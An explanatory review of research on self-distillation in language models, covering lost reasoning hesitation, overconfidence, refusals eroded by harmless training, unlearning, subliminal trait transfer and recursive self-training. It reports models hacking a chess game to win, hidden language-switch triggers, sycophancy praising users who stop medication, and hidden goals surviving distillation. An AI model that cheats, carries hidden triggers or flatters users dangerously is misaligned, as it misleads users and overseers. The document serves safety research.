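A teacher model that has seen the solution to a problem is likely to express little doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this by counting ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". They gave 100 mathematics problems, with varying amounts of help, to a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model that usually got them wrong.

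| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it wrote after seeing a full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Short answers contain fewer words of every kind, but doubt fell faster than length, from 14 words per thousand tokens to fewer than 5.

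The team then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Training on answers it had written without help lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on answers it had written with the full solutions in view lowered it to 20.2%, and lowered accuracy on the much easier MATH500 from 92.2% to 65.5%. Every answer was correct in both cases, so a correctness filter would not have removed any of them.

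On-policy training did similar damage. Kim and colleagues used the method of Hübotter and colleagues, with a frozen teacher that saw full solutions. The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and by about 15% on the 2023 AMC problems, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems raised both scores slightly. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B lost 12.1% with its long-reasoning mode on, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 45.9%. The worst loss was therefore slightly larger than the "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct also ended up below its starting point. The damage was smaller when the teacher saw only the final write-up instead of the full solution.

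The distillation loss seems to be largest where the student stops to reconsider. Student and teacher disagreed more than average at every word of doubt the team examined, with disagreement 1.9 times the average for one form of "Wait" and 6.8 times for one form of "Hmm". One AIME problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits, given the sums of its rows and columns. The distilled model correctly worked out that the two digits in each column add up to 9 and that the top row adds up to 8, but then left out the top-row condition and answered 1,000. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept checking its work and found the right answer, 45.

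To test whether losing the words of doubt causes the decline, Kim and colleagues penalised them during ordinary reinforcement learning. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than in self-distillation. This is decent evidence of cause and effect, but the penalty also discourages the checking that usually follows a "wait", so the experiment can't show that the words themselves matter. Asking the teacher to include plenty of uncertainty raised the count of these words from 8.8 to 31.4 per answer, but the student still got much worse. The decline was larger when the teacher slowly followed the student's updates than when it was frozen.

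Hübotter and colleagues had earlier found that the same method produced shorter answers and higher accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference in results to task coverage, meaning how many kinds of problem the training includes and whether the tests go beyond them. Hübotter's team used a chemistry set with 2,400 questions of only six types, and a coding set with the same 131 problems for training and testing. Kim's team trained on about 14,000 varied mathematics problems and tested on different ones.

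They also varied the number of training problems from 1 to 512, using Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode off. With 128 problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores, with answers up to eight times shorter. At 512 it fell behind reinforcement learning. Performance on unfamiliar problems suffered most when the training set was smallest. A developer who tests only on familiar tasks would therefore see a faster, more concise model and not notice that it had become worse at unfamiliar ones.

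Showing the teacher a full solution doesn't always do harm. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* found that it raised the average score on three competition sets from 35.9% to 43.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 62.1% to 66.7% for the 8B model. Short hints beat full solutions by about 1.5 points in the 4B and 8B models. But the teacher had long reasoning on while the students answered with it off, so the teacher may have encouraged more reasoning. The scores also come from the best of eight checkpoints for each test, which would hide a later decline. When Kim and colleagues tried a similar mixed setup on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose at first and then fell. The risk is probably greatest for models that already reason at length, because they have more useful hesitation to lose.

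### Stated confidence

Writing "maybe" halfway through a calculation is different from telling a user that the final answer may be wrong. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied the second by having models end each answer with a confidence score. A teacher that has seen the solution can justifiably report near-certainty. If the teacher is right 95% of the time and the student only 60%, a student that copies the teacher's 95% confidence will be overconfident by 35 percentage points.

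Confidence did rise in all eight of the team's comparisons, which covered two models, two kinds of task and two self-distillation methods. With the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on science questions rose from 90% to 97%. Its accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 59 points to 48. The gap also narrowed in the other seven comparisons, although the team describes it as widening.

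The damage is clearer in how well the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On tool-use tasks, Qwen3-8B gave a right answer a strictly higher score than a wrong one in about 40% of pairs before training, but in only 8.5% afterward, because it then reported almost the same score every time. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct improved on the same measure, from 35% to 50%.

*The Illusion of Certainty* also describes a fix. The student attempts each problem several times, and its measured success rate replaces the confidence score in the training target. With this method, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on tool use was 69.9% and its accuracy was 70.6%, no lower than with the standard method. Distillation can therefore preserve candour if the training data include examples of it. In the main experiments, the method required an outside check on which of the student's attempts were right.

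### Refusals lost to harmless training

The two-parameter model predicts that a student can become more willing to help with harmful requests without training on any such requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal et al., 2026) tested this on three students that had already learned to refuse. Each trained on about 15,000 harmless instructions, with half the loss coming from reference answers and half from a larger teacher in the same model family.

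They also varied the prompt template. Chat models normally receive each message wrapped in special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The team trained some students with these markers and others without them, then tested them all with markers, as in ordinary use. The table shows how often the students complied with harmful requests in two standard tests.

| Student and test | Before | Distilled without markers | Distilled with markers |
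|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate refusals with the chat markers, and that training on many cheerful answers in the same format weakens the association. Their measurements inside the models fit this explanation. In each model, they found the direction that best separates its internal responses to harmful and harmless prompts. The cosine similarity between this direction and the original model's was 0.97 to 0.99 after training without the markers, but 0.53 to 0.75 after training with them.

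When only the student or only the teacher saw the markers, most of the damage disappeared. The paper names the student's template as the main cause, but its figures suggest the cause is the combination of student and teacher markers. For Gemma on SORRY-Bench, the markers added 2.3 points when only the student saw them and 35.3 when both did.

Distillation isn't clearly the cause, either. Gemma reached 53.2% on SORRY-Bench after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data with markers and no teacher, slightly worse than with a teacher. Llama, however, did considerably worse on HarmBench with a teacher (39.8%) than without one (22.5%). The safest conclusion is that harmless training data can erode refusals, and a distillation loss doesn't prevent this and sometimes makes it worse. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) raises the same concern about medical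 student models trained only on a teacher's harmless answers.

Including refusals in the training data may not be enough to preserve safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became less safe after learning from a teacher's safe responses. 3.1% of attacks on the teacher succeeded, and one suggested explanation is that distillation magnified the teacher's small weaknesses.

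Distillation can also lose an unwanted trait while keeping a wanted one. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher steered towards refusal rejected nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student learned to refuse unsafe requests without becoming overcautious about harmless ones.

### Three routes to a reasoning model

Distillation could also weaken traits other than refusal. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared released reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same families. They grouped the reasoning models by training method: fine-tuning on written reasoning, reinforcement learning, or distillation from a stronger teacher. The table gives each group's averages under ordinary prompts.

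| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to make a moral judgement | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Refusals on events after the training data end | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

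Distillation improved some traits and weakened others, which a single overall "alignment" score would not show. Toxicity stayed close to its original level, and privacy improved. When the prompt included examples of protecting personal data, the distilled models leaked such data in 5% of cases, compared with 22% for the instruction-tuned models. But the distilled models gave more stereotyped answers and declined less often when asked about events they couldn't know about. Their safety score on HADES, a set of adversarial prompts, fell from 80% to 20%.

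The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each route. DeepScaleR, one of the reinforcement-learning models, started from a model that DeepSeek had already distilled. DeepSeek built its smallest distilled model from a mathematics model that had no instruction tuning, and therefore no learned refusals to lose. Some of what distillation seems to erode is therefore something the student never acquired, as with the fresh student in the two-parameter example.

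### Distilling away a hidden capability

Distillation's failure to pass on a trait is useful when developers want to remove a capability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Ordinary unlearning methods train a model to stop showing the knowledge, and a little further training usually brings it back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for leading methods.

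*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can behave almost exactly like one that never learned a skill, yet still relearn that skill quickly. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model's parameters and the other from random ones. Both ended with almost no mismatch. When both were fine-tuned on Korean for 500 steps, the student with inherited parameters picked it up again quickly, while the one that started from random parameters was about as slow as the oracle. The same thing happened in arithmetic, with addition and subtraction as the permitted skill and multiplication and division as the forbidden one.

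A second toy model shows how nearly equal outputs can hide such a difference. In it, a skill is the product u × v, where v is the knowledge and u is a switch that lets the model use it. Suppression leaves v at 1 and sets u to 0, while a fresh student starts with both at 0.01, so the skill is near zero in both. Gradient descent then trains the skill towards 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The suppressed model passes 0.5 after 6 steps because it only has to turn the switch back on, while the fresh student takes 48 because it has to build both parts.

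Developers have no oracle in practice, so Lee and colleagues used suppressed models as teachers instead. They tried three unlearning methods and, for each, trained a fresh student with the same architecture on the suppressed model's output probabilities. The students always resisted relearning better than their teachers, and some came close to a model that had never seen the forbidden data. But even a fresh student can learn a capability that still shows up in the teacher's outputs. The weakest result came from an arithmetic teacher that still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems, compared with 1.3% for the best one.

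Training from random parameters is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting parameters are

(1 − α) × suppressed parameters + αβ × random noise

With α = 0 the student inherits everything, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. Larger values of α made relearning harder, but the repair took longer. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

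The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. The team suppressed Gemma-2-2B's knowledge related to weapons, then shrank all the model's parameters by a quarter and repaired it. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on a general knowledge test was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 0.015% as much data as the original training.

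Later work supports the idea that distillation suppresses knowledge more robustly than a prompt can. *DUET* (2026) used a prompt to suppress a model's knowledge of Harry Potter, then distilled the prompted behaviour into the parameters. An instruction to ignore previous instructions raised the prompted model's score on forbidden questions from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the original model's 40, but hardly changed the distilled model's score. In *Divergence Decoding* (2026), a distilled model revealed no more under repeated sampling than one retrained without the forbidden data. However, these tests are easier to pass than relearning tests, and Lee's student with inherited parameters also behaved perfectly until it was fine-tuned.

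### Why hidden goals are a harder case

Researchers can measure refusals, doubt or Korean by prompting a model and counting how often each appears. But none of these experiments used a model with a known hidden goal, so they don't show whether distillation would remove one. The Korean experiment suggests that starting parameters would matter, because a student with inherited parameters might keep a goal while matching a teacher without that goal on every training example. Most self-distillation of language models starts from inherited parameters, so good behaviour afterwards is weak evidence that an old goal is gone.

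A fresh student would be safer if the goal had never affected the teacher's outputs on the training text. But a goal strong enough to matter may slightly influence many of the teacher's ordinary decisions, and the student would then learn to copy that influence. The goal might also pass to the student through data that look unrelated to it.

Relearning tests are also less useful here. The experimenters knew that the hidden skill was Korean, but a developer may not know which goal to look for. Training on examples of a goal could also instil it in any model, so success would suggest the goal was already there only if the model learned it unusually fast. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model a known goal, training it to hide that goal, and distilling the model into two students, one with fresh parameters and one with inherited parameters. If the second student relearned the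 goal much faster than the first, some of the goal had probably survived in the parameters.

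## The case that distillation passes on traits the data do not show

Distillation can also pass on a trait through data that look unrelated to it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in April 2026. The effect is strongest when the teacher and student started as the same model, as they always do when a language model trains on its own outputs.

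### Owls in lists of numbers

In the basic experiment, a teacher model gets a system prompt (an instruction that precedes every conversation) telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. It then continues short lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers in the requested format. They use the rest to fine-tune a copy of the original model, without the system prompt. When they ask this student for its favourite animal, it answers "owl" more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

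The original study tested for animal preferences and misaligned behaviour. Its teachers got their trait from a prompt or from fine-tuning, and they produced training data in the form of numbers, code or written reasoning. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, through a fine-tuning service that is no longer available. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment on open models with ten animals and confirmed the general finding. Its control students trained on numbers from the same model without the animal prompt, so training on numbers alone can't explain the difference between the two groups of students.

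The experiments also tested preferences for politicians, and some effects were very large. The control version of Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher mentioned him in about 78%.

The lists show very little sign of the trait. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at separating a biased teacher's lists from control lists, where guessing would score 0.5. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the original team couldn't identify the trait either, whether they asked language models to judge the data or put the data in a model's prompt. Shuffling the numbers within each answer eliminated the effect, so the signal probably lies partly in their order.

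Ordinary prose can also transmit a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal paraphrased existing text, and strict filters kept only faithful paraphrases. Student models trained on these paraphrases still showed an increase of up to 19 percentage points in their preference for that animal. The preference transferred even when the text contradicted it.

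### Cheating, triggers and flattery

Traits more worrying than a fondness for owls also pass from teacher to student this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task that a model can win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on 100,000 number lists from this teacher tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers did so in at most 7.3% of games.

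The same team trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on the teacher's number lists, a student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names. A developer who didn't know the trigger could easily miss this behavior.

Skills also transferred. A teacher trained to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and the team removed everything related to counting or spelling. Training a student on the remaining answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when training updated only the attention layers of both models. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

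The best evidence on sycophancy comes from Madl (2026), *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. Madl removed the words that mark agreement or correction from the training loss, and the student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. Four kinds of audit failed to reveal it. This is a less strict test than one that uses number lists, because the training text still included situations that call for agreement or correction.

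### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, whose core argument is short. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. Let J be the derivative of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, on whatever input the training uses. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about JΔ.

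The student starts at θ₀ and tries to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. Its first gradient step, with step size η, is

step = η Jᵀ(JΔ)

where Jᵀ, the transpose of J, converts the desired change in outputs into a change in weights. The inner product of this step with Δ is positive if the step leans towards the teacher's weights and negative if it leans away:

Δ · step = η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

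Because a squared length can't be negative, a small step towards the teacher's outputs on any input, including random numbers, never leads away from the teacher's weights. The inner product is zero only if Δ has no first-order effect on the outputs for that input.

Madl derives the same first step, averaged over inputs, and a version for the cross-entropy loss of language models. In the cross-entropy version, a variance replaces the squared length. It measures how unevenly Δ changes the scores of the possible next tokens and, like the squared length, can't be negative.

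The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because the student's own derivative, K, replaces the first J, and ΔᵀKᵀJΔ can have either sign. In one experiment with a small image network, the teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits but also has a few extra outputs that nobody trains. The student then learns to match only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, found that such a student recognises digits substantially better than chance, but only if it shares the teacher's starting weights.

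### What the theorem doesn't guarantee

A student can move towards the teacher's weights without fully acquiring the teacher's trait. Suppose a model has two adjustable weights, a and b. Its log-odds of naming the owl depend on a, and its log-odds of writing a certain number depend on a + b. The teacher's a is higher by 2, which raises both log-odds by 2. A student that learns only the number raises a and b by 1 each. If it named the owl 5% of the time before training, it does so 12.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 28% for the teacher.

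If the owl depends on a − 3b instead, the teacher still names it 28% of the time and the student makes exactly the same move towards the teacher's weights, but the student's own rate falls to 0.7%. To first order, this reversal can't happen if Δ is a single gradient step towards preferring owls, because the student's step then has a component in the direction that increases that preference fastest. Real teachers take many steps, so a reversal is still possible. Van der Weijden and colleagues found some cases in which Qwen students trained on lists from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers were less likely than the control to name that animal.

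The theorem also covers only one small step and does not give the size of the effect. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed the digit experiment through a whole training run. The update helped digit recognition on 78% of steps, but the average cosine between the two gradients was only 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles. These small effects still accumulated to produce an average accuracy of 55%, with individual runs between 26% and 76%.

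The theorem also does not apply directly to the best-known experiments, because it covers only teachers whose weights have changed. In those experiments, the teacher's preference for owls comes from its system prompt, so its weights are the same as the student's and there is no Δ.

### Steering vectors, drift and related traits

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of subliminal learning that covers prompted teachers. A steering vector is a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations to produce a trait. The team computed the average change that an animal prompt makes to the activations. Adding this vector without the prompt largely reproduced subliminal learning, and removing the vector from a prompted teacher's activations while it wrote the lists eliminated nearly all the transfer. The student's activations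 had shifted in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait.

Adding a constant vector has the same effect as changing a bias parameter, so a prompt that acts like a steering vector is similar to the small weight change in the theorem. The account also explains why transfer depends on the teacher and student sharing an origin. The vector affects what the model says about animals and, through quirks of that model, which numbers it chooses. A student with the same quirks can learn the vector from the numbers alone.

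A steering vector is probably not the whole explanation. Hadley and Gultepe found the expected vector in students of steered teachers but not in students of prompted ones. They computed it from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues used the teacher's own system prompt. This difference may explain part of the disagreement. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on letter counting. It reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for the best student. On counts outside the training range, the vector scored 0% and the student 11.1%.

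*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies how the signal builds up. For each list, the team computes the gap between the list's log-probability with the biased prompt and its log-probability without it. When the teacher writes the lists under the biased prompt, the expected gap is a KL divergence, so the gap is positive on average. The gap barely predicted the effect of a single training example, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When the team grouped the examples by gap and trained for 200 steps on each group, the gap's correlation with the total drift was between 0.77 and 0.85. Some increase is expected because averaging over groups removes noise, but the result fits the slow accumulation in the digit experiment.

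In one experiment with a misaligned teacher, penalising movement along the trait direction reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with only a small loss of accuracy on the number task. This defence requires knowing which trait to look for.

The student may also pick up a different trait from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise a student's probability of naming green more than its probability of naming emerald. In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, each with 30 candidate traits, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait still gained the most in about 25% of comparisons, compared with the 3% expected by chance.

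A student sometimes picks up the topic of its teacher's preference without the teacher's attitude towards it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students of cat-loving teachers named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, compared with 39% for students of cat-hating teachers and 8% for the original model. The attitude did transfer for the colour crimson, which students of crimson-loving teachers named as a favourite in 65% of answers and students of crimson-hating teachers in only 3%. A prompt that tells a teacher to avoid some behaviour could therefore have an unintended effect on its student, although nobody in these experiments tested this with a behaviour such as flattery.

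### When transfer fails

Many attempts at subliminal learning transfer little or nothing. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) link the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions it can use. Transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

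In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trace much of this to the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. The table shows how often their Qwen2.5-7B students named the teacher's favourite animal.

| Student | Training lists | Named the animal |
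|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10,000 (cat) | 62% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 10,000 (cat) | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 128, with a penalty on large weights | 10,000 (cat) | 78% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 25,800 (cat) | 87% |
| All weights trained | 25,800 (cat) | 3% |
| All weights trained | 1,000,000 (owl) | 86% |

Their explanation is that a student can fit a few lists by memorising them, but a restricted student, or one with many lists, does better by learning the single change that produced them all. At high ranks, training 40 times on the same 10,000 lists had less effect than training twice on 25,800 different ones. This gives reason to doubt that regularization will keep unwanted traits out. It also means that the failures to pass on traits with full fine-tuning are little evidence that training on large datasets won't pass them on.

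These figures are close to a worst case, because the team reported the learning rate that produced the most transfer. When they instead chose the rate at which the trained model best predicted new lists, cat and dolphin preferences still transferred at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences hardly did. Transfer also depends on how the teacher is made. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) got transfer in all four models when they steered the teacher, even with full fine-tuning, but in only one when they prompted it.

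Reported differences between models and traits may also depend on the settings. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral-8B and suggest that its immunity is worth studying. Nief and colleagues also found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe, with three times as many lists and tuned settings, got preferences close to 100% in the 8-billion-parameter version. Blank and colleagues found that preferences for some animals, including frogs and rabbits, did not transfer, which they attribute to weak steering vectors. In Feng and colleagues' rank-1 students, preferences for frogs and rabbits transferred strongly, but a preference for leopards still did not.

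A trait can also show up only under certain conditions, so a test can miss it. Nief and colleagues trained one student on a wolf-loving teacher's lists under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's usual system prompt. With no system prompt it did so in 13.0%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

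### Transfer between model families

In the original study, number lists from GPT-4.1 did not pass a love of owls to a Qwen model. With much more data, a preference can pass weakly between different models. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a million lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Llama model then named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

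Traits pass more easily between model families when the prompts are broader. In an experiment called phantom transfer, Draganov and colleagues had a teacher model answer ordinary instructions while favouring a particular subject, such as Catholicism. They used fixed rules and a language-model judge, told what to look for, to remove every answer that referred to the subject. Students from other model families still picked up the preference from the remaining answers.

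The transfer may be ordinary learning from clues too faint for the judge to detect. Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 in the Catholicism data contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A different judge rejected about half of a sample of those answers, compared with 2% of the others. In a single run at rank 1, students trained on data filtered by the new judge named Catholicism about half as often. Number lists leave little room for such clues, so transfer through them depends mainly on quirks that teacher and student share. Answers to varied questions can carry both kinds of signal.

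### What a shared origin means for self-distillation

If the teacher is an exact, unprompted copy of the student, it has no differences to pass on, and the student is already at the fixed point of naive self-training. But useful recipes change the teacher in some way, and that change may include more than the developer wanted.

Context distillation is the clearest case. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, point out that subliminal learning from a prompted teacher is context distillation on unrelated questions. A developer who gives the teacher a long prompt to help teach the student mathematics may therefore also pass on the prompt's other effects, even through answers that contain only mathematics.

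*Ring-Zero* is an example of the other common case. Its developers train the original base model on solutions from a version that has already been through reinforcement learning, so Δ includes everything the reinforcement learning changed. If it also taught that version to exploit flaws in tests, the theorem gives some reason to expect that training on correct, honest solutions could pass on part of this habit.

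The same process could preserve good traits. A teacher whose extra training made it more candid might pass on some candour through text that never expresses doubt. This is consistent with Budathoki and colleagues' finding that refusals disappeared, because their teachers were larger models and so couldn't share the students' starting weights. Starting a student from random weights prevents most of this transfer, of both good and bad traits.

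Reading the data is even less informative with on-policy methods. The theorem holds for any input, including the student's own writing, so a harmless transcript is weak evidence of what the student is learning from the teacher's probabilities. A student can also learn more from probabilities than from sampled text. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network. The predictions of a student that matched the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, while those of a student trained on the sampled words explained none. Feng and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to on-policy self-distillation.

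So inspecting the text can't rule out that a trait was passed on, but other checks can sometimes detect one. Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt that makes the training data most likely under the original model. In theory, given unlimited unfiltered samples, this is the prompt the teacher had. On number lists from teachers that loved a particular animal, the search identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also identified traits that the students had not visibly acquired, and changing how those students were trained made some of these traits appear.

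The search was less reliable with steered teachers. It may also miss traits that no short prompt can describe, such as the skills in *Beyond Owls*, for which Dubiński and colleagues found no prompt that matched their student models. A suspicious prompt is good evidence of a problem, but if the search finds none, the developer still has to test the student itself, under the system prompts and triggers it will receive in use.

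## Whether traits grow over repeated rounds

A trait that survives one round of distillation can fade, hold or grow in later rounds. Two studies seem to disagree about which is most likely. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found that traits rarely grow. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), models that at first refused most harmful requests ended up complying with nearly all of them, even though they trained only on their own answers. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each round carries over from the one before.

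### Seven traits and a 15-point threshold

Roe and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of one trait. They tried seven traits: sycophancy, misalignment (in the form of reckless financial advice), hopelessness, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism, a mystical tone they call bliss, and pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA. This seed model then answered everyday questions about work, health and relationships, and its answers became the training data for the next model. In the main experiments, every new model started from the original weights, so only the text carried over between rounds.

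GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait and for coherence. The team counted a run as showing growth if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth round or later. They chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the scores, but this makes the test insensitive to rare traits. For example, a trait score that rises from 2 to 14 has grown sevenfold but doesn't count. A run also can't count if its seed model scores 86 or higher, because the scale ends at 100.

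By this standard, growth was unusual, and a small change in the setup could prevent it. Optimism grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40 answers. With two more seed examples, optimism fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger datasets mostly made traits more stable. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed roughly level, and in some runs it lasted for 20 rounds without growing. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, 12 of 270 runs showed growth.

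The team also repeated some of the chat experiments with new random seeds. The trait grew in 43 of 170 runs (25.3%) when they kept the seed model, but in only 1 of 170 (0.6%) when they retrained it as well.

Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 runs in which a trait grew, and the other traits grew in only 7 of 110 runs. The 0.6% is low partly because retraining often failed to implant the trait. Increasing the seed examples from 14 to 16 raised the seed model's hopelessness score from about 5 to about 40, so a slightly unlucky retraining left later rounds with almost nothing to amplify. The 0.6% is therefore better evidence that tiny seed datasets are unreliable than that later rounds are harmless.

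Models usually became less coherent as a trait grew. The optimistic model that reached nearly the maximum score was mostly repeating emojis by then, and hopeless models got stuck repeating apologies. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, since a developer would be unlikely to release such a model. Sycophancy was an exception. Models that became more sycophantic stayed fluent while praising users for dangerous decisions, such as stopping their medication. The deterrent is therefore weak for one of the traits developers have most reason to worry about.

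### Preference training, with and without restarts

The results changed when the team replaced copying with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The team took the chosen answer from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, as if users always preferred the newer version.

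When each round continued from the previous round's weights, optimism and bliss rose strongly, in some runs to an extreme. Contempt for humanity rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. When each round restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared. The only restarted setup that showed growth used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its scores stopped rising after the second round.

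A simple calculation suggests why restarting makes such a difference. Let x be the trait's lead, meaning how far its log-odds are above the original model's. The training signal comes from the difference between the latest model and the original, so suppose one round adds k × x to the log-odds of whichever model it starts from. Then

lead after a round with weights carried over = x + kx

lead after a round with a restart = kx

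In the table, the original model shows the trait 5% of the time, the seed model's lead is 1, and k = 0.5.

| Round | Weights carried over | Restarted each round |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 13% | 13% |
| 1 | 19% | 8% |
| 2 | 33% | 6% |
| 3 | 61% | 6% |
| 4 | 89% | 5% |

When weights carry over between rounds, any positive k makes the lead grow. With restarts, the lead shrinks as long as k is below 1. Restarting is therefore a useful defence, but the trait would still grow if training in each round were strong enough to push k above 1. Real DPO runs are more complicated, and k wouldn't stay constant.

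Carrying the weights over from one round to the next isn't enough by itself to make a trait grow. Roe and colleagues also trained a single model continuously on its own documents, with no preference for newer answers, and found no growth. Copying can at best keep the lead at x, whichever weights the student starts from.

### A harmless cue and a moving teacher

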